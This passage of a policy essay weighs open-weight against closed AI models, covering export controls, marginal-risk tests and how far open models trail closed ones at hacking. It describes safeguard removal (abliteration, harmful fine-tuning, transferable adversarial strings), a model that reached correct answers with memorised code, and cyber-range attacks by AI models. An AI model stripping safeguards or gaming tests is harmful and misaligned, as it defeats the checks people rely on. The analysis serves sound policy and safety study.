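Some researchers in Europe and Canada want their governments to depend less on both powers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which Bengio wrote with researchers from institutes in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Sweden, calls on mid-sized economies to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes the blueprint's warning that countries unable to build advanced models or obtain the hardware to train them must choose "between dependence and weakness". The suspension of Anthropic's models seven months later made this warning much more credible.

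Countries can share the cost of building a competitive model. If one costs $1 billion, including failed attempts, ten countries could build it together for $100 million each. If each spent that amount on its own project, they would probably end up with ten weaker models. Governments are now closer to this second approach, with many separate sovereign AI projects. The UN panel also thinks it may take coalitions to gather enough data, money, computing power, energy and talent.

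Funding one model would be easier than sustaining the project. A model falls behind within months, so the members would have to keep paying through elections and budget cuts. They would need to agree on where to put the data centre, which languages to favour, who may hold the weights and what happens when a member leaves. They would still depend on American chip designs. The Netherlands could offer some leverage through ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips, but using it against the United States would be drastic.

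A country like Togo could contribute little money or hardware to such a consortium and would benefit only if the members chose to share. The members could promise cheap access and help with local testing from the start, which would bring the project closer to what developing countries want from the UN. However, the consortium would be another frontier developer, adding to the competition that treaty supporters fear unless its member governments held it to stricter testing than the American and Chinese companies accept.

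## The case for open research and open models

A government that has downloaded a model's weights can run it without joining a consortium or needing the US government's permission. This is one of several arguments for openness, made by groups with different interests. Academic researchers want models they can examine. Companies such as Mistral in France and Alibaba in China release weights partly to win customers. The American and Chinese governments each want other countries to build on their own country's models.

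Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* brought many of these groups together just before the Bletchley summit in 2023. Its 1,821 signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models, but thought they can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They included Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies released open weights and stood to gain from light regulation. Maria Ressa, who had no such stake, also signed, and later announced the call for AI red lines. Her two positions are compatible because the statement endorsed a range of approaches "from open source to open science" and did not ask developers to release every model. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models.

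### Reasons to publish research

Outsiders find faults that developers miss. A developer tests for the failures it can think of, mostly in languages its staff know, and usually with a launch date approaching. If each outside team has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw and the teams work independently, the chance that at least one of 20 teams finds it is 64%. The chance would be lower if they all used the same tests.

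This argument supports publishing test methods and results, but often doesn't require releasing model weights. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 even though the model was closed, and Anthropic could then fix the problem for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

Open weights are more useful when the developer is uncooperative. A tester who runs a model on her own machine can try thousands of prompts without the developer blocking her account or changing the model partway through. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent testers found the safeguards of the leading Chinese open models far easier to bypass with prompts than those of American models. Several of the Chinese models also wrote less secure code for some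 users than for others. A company deciding whether to adopt one of these models would want to know about these problems even if the developer did not disclose them.

Openness also lets scientists reproduce each other's results. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in many published papers. After users complained, OpenAI kept the model available through a research programme. If the model had been open-weight, researchers could have stored a copy and rerun their experiments without needing OpenAI's permission. A company could meet much of the same need by promising to keep dated versions of its closed models available for ten years, provided it survived and kept its promise.

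Scientists use open-weight models heavily, though reproducibility may not be the main reason. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used language models in research. Among papers relying on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family in the first half of 2026. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, while the share using Alibaba's Qwen rose to 22.0%.

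Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% to 8.6% between 2025 and 2026, and Mistral's models stayed below 1%. These Western open-weight models should have gained too if scientists were choosing openness for its own sake. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China, so some researchers there had fewer closed models to choose from. Price, performance and language probably mattered as well.

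### Reasons to publish weights

Some safety research needs access to a model's internals. As a model processes a request, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Anyone with the weights can record and change these numbers, which is impossible through an ordinary chat service.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used this kind of access to study how chat models refuse harmful requests. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). For each model, they compared the average activations for the two kinds of instruction and found a single pattern that largely controlled refusal. Removing the pattern made the model mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

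This finding showed developers that a model's safety training can depend on one easily removable feature. It is also the basis of abliteration, the safeguard-removal technique that the Paris Call mentions, so it helps both people who want to strengthen safeguards and people who want to remove them. The team needed the models' weights, but developers could have provided them privately. Research of this kind is possible without public weights, and Anthropic studies the internals of its own closed models. But public weights let the team compare models from several companies without negotiating with each one, and no developer could choose which researchers took part or veto an embarrassing result.

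The need for public weights is clearer when people want to adapt a model. In fine-tuning, a developer continues a model's training on a smaller set of new examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor programming tool, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

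*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analyses 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models from a public leaderboard. Original developers released only 189 of them, and the other 1,792 are adaptations made by other people. The number of adaptations shows how easy it is to adapt an open model, but it is little evidence of their quality, because a hobbyist's experiment and a hospital's diagnostic tool each count as one model.

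A local copy also protects its user from a sudden cutoff. A European company running Kimi on its own servers would not have been affected when Washington suspended Fable 5. The company would still need chips, engineers and electricity, and it would depend on Moonshot for the next version.

Finally, open weights can limit the power of a few companies. The Manhattan Institute explains that when several cloud companies can offer the same model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Start-ups can also build products without paying for pre-training. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* similarly argues that open AI lowers the barrier to entry and could speed up innovation.

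Prices give this argument some support. A congressional report from November 2026 finds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token (a word or part of a word), according to Uren. A cheaper model may need more tokens or more correction to do the same work. But Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all said, according to the report, that Chinese open-weight models were competitive on both performance and cost.

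Openness can also shift power from one company to another. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 69% of new adaptations on Hugging Face by February 2026. Alibaba can't withdraw the copies people already have, so it has less power over its users than OpenAI has over its customers. But it can decide what to release next, and it sells the cloud services on which many people run its models. *Beyond the binary*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, lists this kind of indirect demand among developers' commercial reasons for releasing weights.

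### Weights without data or code

Critics object that most "open" models are only partly open. As is normal, DeepSeek released R1's weights without its training data or training code. Without the data, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model solved a test question or had memorised it. They also can't trace a bias or a strange answer to its source, or check whether someone planted examples that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Dunivin therefore warns against treating the use of open weights as evidence of open science.

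A few developers answer the objection by publishing nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases the weights, training data and code of its Olmo models, and copies of the models saved during training. Researchers can search the data for a test question or see when during training an ability appeared. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, code and the means to reconstruct its training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages.

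These projects show that full openness is possible, but so far only well below the frontier. The largest Olmo and Apertus models of 2025 had 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion. Companies also have reasons to keep their data private, since publishing it can reveal commercial methods and give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit.

Nathan Lambert, who helped write Ai2's advice to the White House, warned in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* in July 2025 that without better fully open models, academics could have plenty of computing power but only unrepresentative models to study. The following month, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's work on fully open models. That is a large sum for academic research, but a leading system can cost several times as much.

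### How widely people use open models

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. The table shows total downloads since November 2023, grouped by where the developer has its headquarters.

| Developer's region | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9-fold |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1-fold |
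| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5-fold |

Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Their share of new adaptations rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because an automated program may download the same model thousands of times and a company may download it once to serve a million customers. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop. Much of the demonstrated demand is therefore for small models, while the arguments over safety are mainly about large ones.

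OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different models, gives a better picture of how much work the models do. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic it handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models, so this figure probably overstates open-weight models' share in the wider economy. But it also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, and according to the congressional report, counting them could make the use of Chinese models much greater. All of these figures measure use, and researchers know much less about the economic benefit. CFG found few studies of it in 2025 and had to infer the likely value from research on open-source software.

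### Which developers still release weights

Meta was once the strongest supporter of openness among the large American developers. In July 2025, three months after it released Llama 4, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Lambert and Brand note that Meta released few models in the following months. Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later.

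OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in August 2025, when it released two GPT-OSS models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Lambert and Brand find that the larger one has been exceptionally popular for its size, which suggests that American models can still attract users when companies release good ones. The Manhattan Institute complains that nobody can plan around such one-off releases, and that leading American developers keep even their older models closed. These developers do so partly because they fear distillation by competitors.

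### American policy

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order said little about open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), devotes a section to them. It says they give start-ups flexibility, help organisations with sensitive data and make rigorous academic research possible. It also says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and calls for leading American models "founded on American values".

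The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models' weights. It recommends easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for smaller businesses that want to adopt open models. These measures could help a university lab, but they give OpenAI or Google little reason to publish a model that earns money.

In August 2026 the White House went further and excluded American open-weight models from its voluntary pre-release testing. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the White House had no plans to publish the testing framework. According to Xinhua, only closed models with the most advanced cyber capabilities qualify for review, though officials could include open models later if their capabilities improved sharply.

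This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Since nobody can recall published weights, testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The best defence is that American open models are less capable than the leading closed ones, and few would have qualified for testing anyway.

US officials are less relaxed about Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose online any use of Chinese models. November's congressional report recommends building up an American alternative. As one way to do this, the Manhattan Institute has suggested letting developers cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they agree to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. But the White House's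 list of 15 critical technologies does not include open-weight AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

### Chinese policy

Chinese companies started behind their American rivals, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing model weights won them trust and users around the world, though it cost them some revenue. Chinese officials have supported this openness, but they are now less willing to leave decisions about it to the companies. In July 2026 they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

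On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that they would cover the weights and source code of some models trained on "important data" (data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety). These models would also need to have at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, or rank in the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, instead says that meeting a technical threshold would be enough, whatever data the model was trained on, and adds a third threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Under this second reading, the rules would cover many more models.

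China's proposed export controls on AI technology include generous exemptions. Overseas customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry told Global Times (*China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*) that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls, and that open-source projects would get automatic licences once they registered.

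Companies began registering at once, before the rules were final. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to state television saying companies could keep selling "as usual". Registering in less than a week is a light burden, but it also gives officials notice of a release while they can still stop it. An Indian company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can keep using its current version whatever Beijing decides, but it can no longer be sure of getting the next one.

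## The case for limits on what is published

Chinese officials have good reason to want notice of a release, because neither they nor the developer can do much once the weights are public. A company that keeps a model closed can still publish the weights next year if the model proves safe, but it can't take them back after publication if the model proves dangerous. Supporters of limits therefore think a developer in doubt should wait, even if a mistaken delay means losing some months of benefits.

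### What a developer gives up

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and usually add filters that check prompts and answers. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can leave the filters out. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 study led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that deleting a single line of code removed the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

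The refusals are part of the weights and take only a little more work to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. The framework's contributors work for Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, and Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models and so has no commercial reason to exaggerate their dangers.

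Most criminals couldn't retrain the largest models themselves, because that still takes expensive hardware and skilled engineers. But once one capable team has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded its version, everyone else can download it.

A developer that releases a model's weights also can't monitor how people use the model, and usually can't trace an attack back to a user. A company that runs a closed model can notice a customer planning a series of break-ins, close the account and tell the police.

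Publishing a model's weights can weaken the safeguards of other models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Published weights and methods also help competitors catch up. The study estimates that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, which anyone could run on hardware rented for about $4 an hour. If a lead gives a developer time for testing, giving it away may make everyone less safe. But keeping weights private doesn't fully protect a lead. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from two closed American models. They presented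 this only as a possibility, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

### Attackers need one success

Publication helps defenders too, so supporters of limits have to explain why it would help attackers more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares the two effects. Attackers gain little from research that they would have discovered anyway or can't use. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. A large intelligence agency may therefore gain less than a moderately skilled criminal gang.

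Defenders gain if publication leads someone to find a fix and the fix reaches the people who need it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same vulnerable software, and each has a 99% chance of updating it in time. About ten will remain exposed, and an attacker who tries all 1,000 needs to find only one of them.

Some weaknesses have no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

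They wrote before language models could find and repair software flaws well, an ability that may shift the balance towards defenders in cybersecurity. They also left out the wider benefits of open research, so their conclusion is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger and colleagues accept that openness had done more good than harm up to 2023. They argue that some later models could help people build weapons or attack infrastructure, and that publishing the weights would help attackers more than defenders. They think developers should not release such models openly, "at least not initially", though better defences might make them safe to publish later.

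Their argument depends heavily on finding other ways to provide the benefits of open weights. The table lists the main alternatives they suggest and a weakness of each.

| Benefit | Alternative to open weights | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Access for auditors; rewards for people who report failures | Developers may choose friendly auditors |
| Safety research | A service that lets approved scientists retrain a model and examine its internals | Scientists need the developer's permission |
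| New products | Plug-ins, or downloads for companies the developer has checked | Plug-ins allow less adaptation; downloads can leak |
| Wider control over AI | Regulation, public deliberation and sharing of profits | Countries with no authority over the developer gain little |

The alternatives to open release have a mixed record. An early OpenAI reward scheme for ChatGPT attracted more than 1,500 submissions but revealed few problems that the company's own testers had missed. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and someone leaked them within about a week.

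None of these alternatives protects a user from a sudden cutoff the way a local copy does. The study makes a good case for keeping a very dangerous model closed, but doing so harms foreign users more than the study's list of alternatives suggests.

### Lessons from software and biology

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the company privately and publishes the details after a delay. Google's Project Zero team normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. It reported that the average time to fix the flaws it found fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, though other improvements in the industry may have contributed.

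Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this practice works well because programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Some users still update too late. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack disrupted English hospitals in May 2017.

A dangerous ability in an open-weight model is harder to fix than a software flaw, because a criminal who wants the ability has no reason to install a safer version. OpenAI still borrowed delayed disclosure from software security in 2019, when it released successively larger versions of its GPT-2 language model over nine months. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version before OpenAI had finished.

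AI is also making the original practice harder to sustain. Z.ai says its cyber system found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but it had publicly disclosed only 53 when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. If programmers fixed ten of these a week, about 460 would still be unfixed when a 90-day deadline expired.

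Biologists sometimes review a paper's risks before publication. By 2011, two teams had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details. It supported publication after seeing revised papers, and the journals published them in 2012. The review delayed publication by some months and helped prompt US rules for assessing such experiments before they begin. Nobody is known to have misused the papers, but that doesn't prove the review prevented anything.

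A reader of those papers would still need a laboratory and years of training to make the virus. Model weights are much closer to a finished tool, at least for hacking. Someone who asks a model for help with a virus still needs the laboratory. Biologists also depend largely on public grants and journals, which gives reviewers a chance to intervene, while an AI company can pay for its own research and upload the weights itself.

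Acting before the work begins applies better to AI. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections for open-weight models, because models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining far better than models that developers try to fix after training. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Filtering may also work less well for hacking, since a model needs much of the same knowledge for ordinary programming.

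### Options between open and closed

A developer can release a model in stages. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its own services but kept the weights private. KrASIA reports that Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and needed stronger safeguards first. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

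A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. But two weeks gives defenders little time, since companies had needed an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Project Zero. The extra safeguards didn't last either. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic used abliteration to weaken the published model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others can download the weights and repeat the test.

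Vetted access keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The developer checks applicants' identities, decides what the model will do for them and can close their accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes three levels of access that OpenAI introduced in May 2026. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack for a known flaw, while a version for verified defenders wrote one. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group, also ran the attack against a test server and took control of it. OpenAI says it still blocked password theft and attacks on other people's systems.

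Other laboratories also limited access to their most capable cyber models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to about 40 organisations. Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber safeguards. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for professionals who simulate attacks. Shao reports that OpenAI planned to include all Red customers within weeks. A separate level, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work such as reviewing code.

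Vetted access doesn't keep every attacker out. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. But a developer that monitors its service may notice the failed attempts, which it can't do when the model runs on someone else's computer.

The advantage for defenders may last only a few months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute finds that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February.

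Developers can also publish methods without weights. In 2025 Anthropic published a technique for tracing how its closed Claude models reach an answer, and later released software for applying it to open-weight models. Outside scientists could use the software only because other companies had published weights. Publishing only the method is safer for methods of examining a model than for methods of making one more capable, since a well-funded competitor can copy a training method without having the original model.

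The fourth option is to publish weights only below a capability threshold. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for open release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. They want lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Developers would also have to test what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by retraining it.

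OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released the weights of GPT-OSS in 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the result still fell below OpenAI's "High" risk level. Tse and colleagues leave the exact thresholds for open release to an overall judgement, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones.

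A threshold for frontier models would also miss many specialised biology tools. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the report of the same name, says that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

### Who should decide?

The main objection to limits is that they give a few companies more power and let them judge their own products. A company could also exaggerate the danger of a rival's open model to protect its own sales. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may be right, but OpenAI also sells restricted cyber models to businesses. A software company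 in Nairobi that can't join a vetted programme faces the same attackers as companies that can, but without the best tools.

Developers can also misjudge their own safeguards. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, shortly before the release of Fable 5, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for the general release of Mythos-level abilities. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of the model's release.

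Seger and colleagues reply that developers don't have to make these decisions alone. An independent body could decide which researchers get access, so scientists wouldn't need to please the company they are studying. Governments could require audits, publish the results and make companies seek authorisation before releasing the most dangerous models.

Outside evaluators would make the process fairer, but they can miss things too. American and British government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Public bodies can also use their power badly, as the unexplained suspension of Fable 5 showed. A right of appeal would make abuse harder, but a government would still hold considerable power over foreign users.

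No public body can currently stop a dangerous open release everywhere. The White House has excluded American open-weight models from its voluntary testing, and it has no authority over Z.ai. CFG notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Companies that obeyed national limits would lose some business, and the danger would spread anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern, which gives even rival governments a reason to coordinate their limits.

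## How much risk open-weight models add

Whether such limits are worth their drawbacks depends on how much danger a release adds beyond what people can already do, which researchers call the marginal risk. If 40 criminal groups could already carry out a certain attack and a new model lets another 10 do it, the marginal risk comes from those 10. A model that only gives information already found in textbooks adds almost no marginal risk.

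### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a test. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would use the model, to do what, and against whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, by comparing what people can do with the model and without it.
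5. Judge how easily people could build new defences against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) reviewed earlier research and found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many disagreements arose because researchers had covered different steps of a risk assessment. One paper would describe a threat and another the defences, so their conclusions seemed to conflict.

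Firefox's programmers write the browser's code in public, so a security fix can be visible before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a recent experiment in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The threat is that a criminal reads the fix, works out which flaw it repairs and attacks people who haven't updated yet. This risk existed long before language models, but few people had the skill to carry out such an attack. Existing defences include automatic updates and barriers inside the browser that contain an attack. The evidence that open models add to the risk is that one did this work for a price a small gang could pay. To judge how much risk was added, we also need to know what a hired hacker would charge and whether a closed model with its safeguards on would do the same job.

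New defences look fairly easy to build. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, could ship updates sooner or keep a fix out of the public code until the update is ready. The main uncertainty is whether criminals will bother to use this ability. GLM-5.3 seems to add a real risk here, but one that Mozilla alone could reduce considerably. The same ability would be more worrying if it worked on hospital equipment that goes years without an update.

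The result also depends on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, mentions two baselines, closed models and pre-existing technology. Developers sometimes use a third, the open models people can already download, and this is the most lenient. If each of ten releases makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the release before it, no single release looks important, but together they raise the chance by 63%. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, would show the total increase.

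### How far open models trail closed ones

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, attackers can use the same capabilities without a developer's supervision. Defenders therefore have the time between the two releases to prepare.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's general index of capability, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of about three months.

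*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. It estimates that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on several "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps.

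The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds an estimate from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Tester | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Leading open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
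| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| NIST, 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

The last two rows differ by two or three months for the same model, so a single figure is a poor basis for planning. The estimate of four to seven months also understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags. On AISI's main cyber range, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. AISI considers its range results weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges, and it warns that neither supports conclusions about other abilities. A model that is four months behind at hacking could be level with closed models in biology or much further behind them.

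Benchmarks can also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. If Epoch AI's general index understated it by the same proportion, the actual gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse.

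The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), though in some of those runs it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, so memorisation inflates the scores of both kinds of model, and its effect on the gap between them is unclear.

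### Did an open model complete the network attack on schedule?

The lag of four to seven months can be tested on AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones". It requires a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview became the first to complete it. If the lag holds, the first open-weight model should do so between August and November 2026.

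It happened slightly earlier. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed the range in one of ten attempts. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body within NIST. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it released them after the test. That is between three and four months after Mythos Preview's success.

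However, Kimi K3 had not matched Mythos Preview, a model from April. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Kimi K3 succeeded once and averaged 17. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all ten attempts in about 35% of tests, so the date of a first success depends partly on luck. The average number of steps is a more reliable comparison.

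By July, the strongest American models had improved to an average of 28.5 steps. In a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's code, they achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. The range is also easier to attack than a real company's network. It has no human defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, its designers built in a route for the attacker, and the model starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks under those conditions.

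Two closed OpenAI models have since solved a much harder cyber range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards turned off and no human defenders. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, one should solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. If none has done so by summer 2027, the lag on difficult attacks has probably grown.

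The lower price of open models can help attackers too. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on a range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either of two Anthropic models. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with either Anthropic model. The extra attempts would help a lot if the model succeeds occasionally, but little if it always stops at the same step.

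### Evidence from biology

Cyber ranges measure what a model can do by itself. A person who wants to make a biological weapon has to work in a laboratory, so biological risk is better measured by how much a model helps that person.

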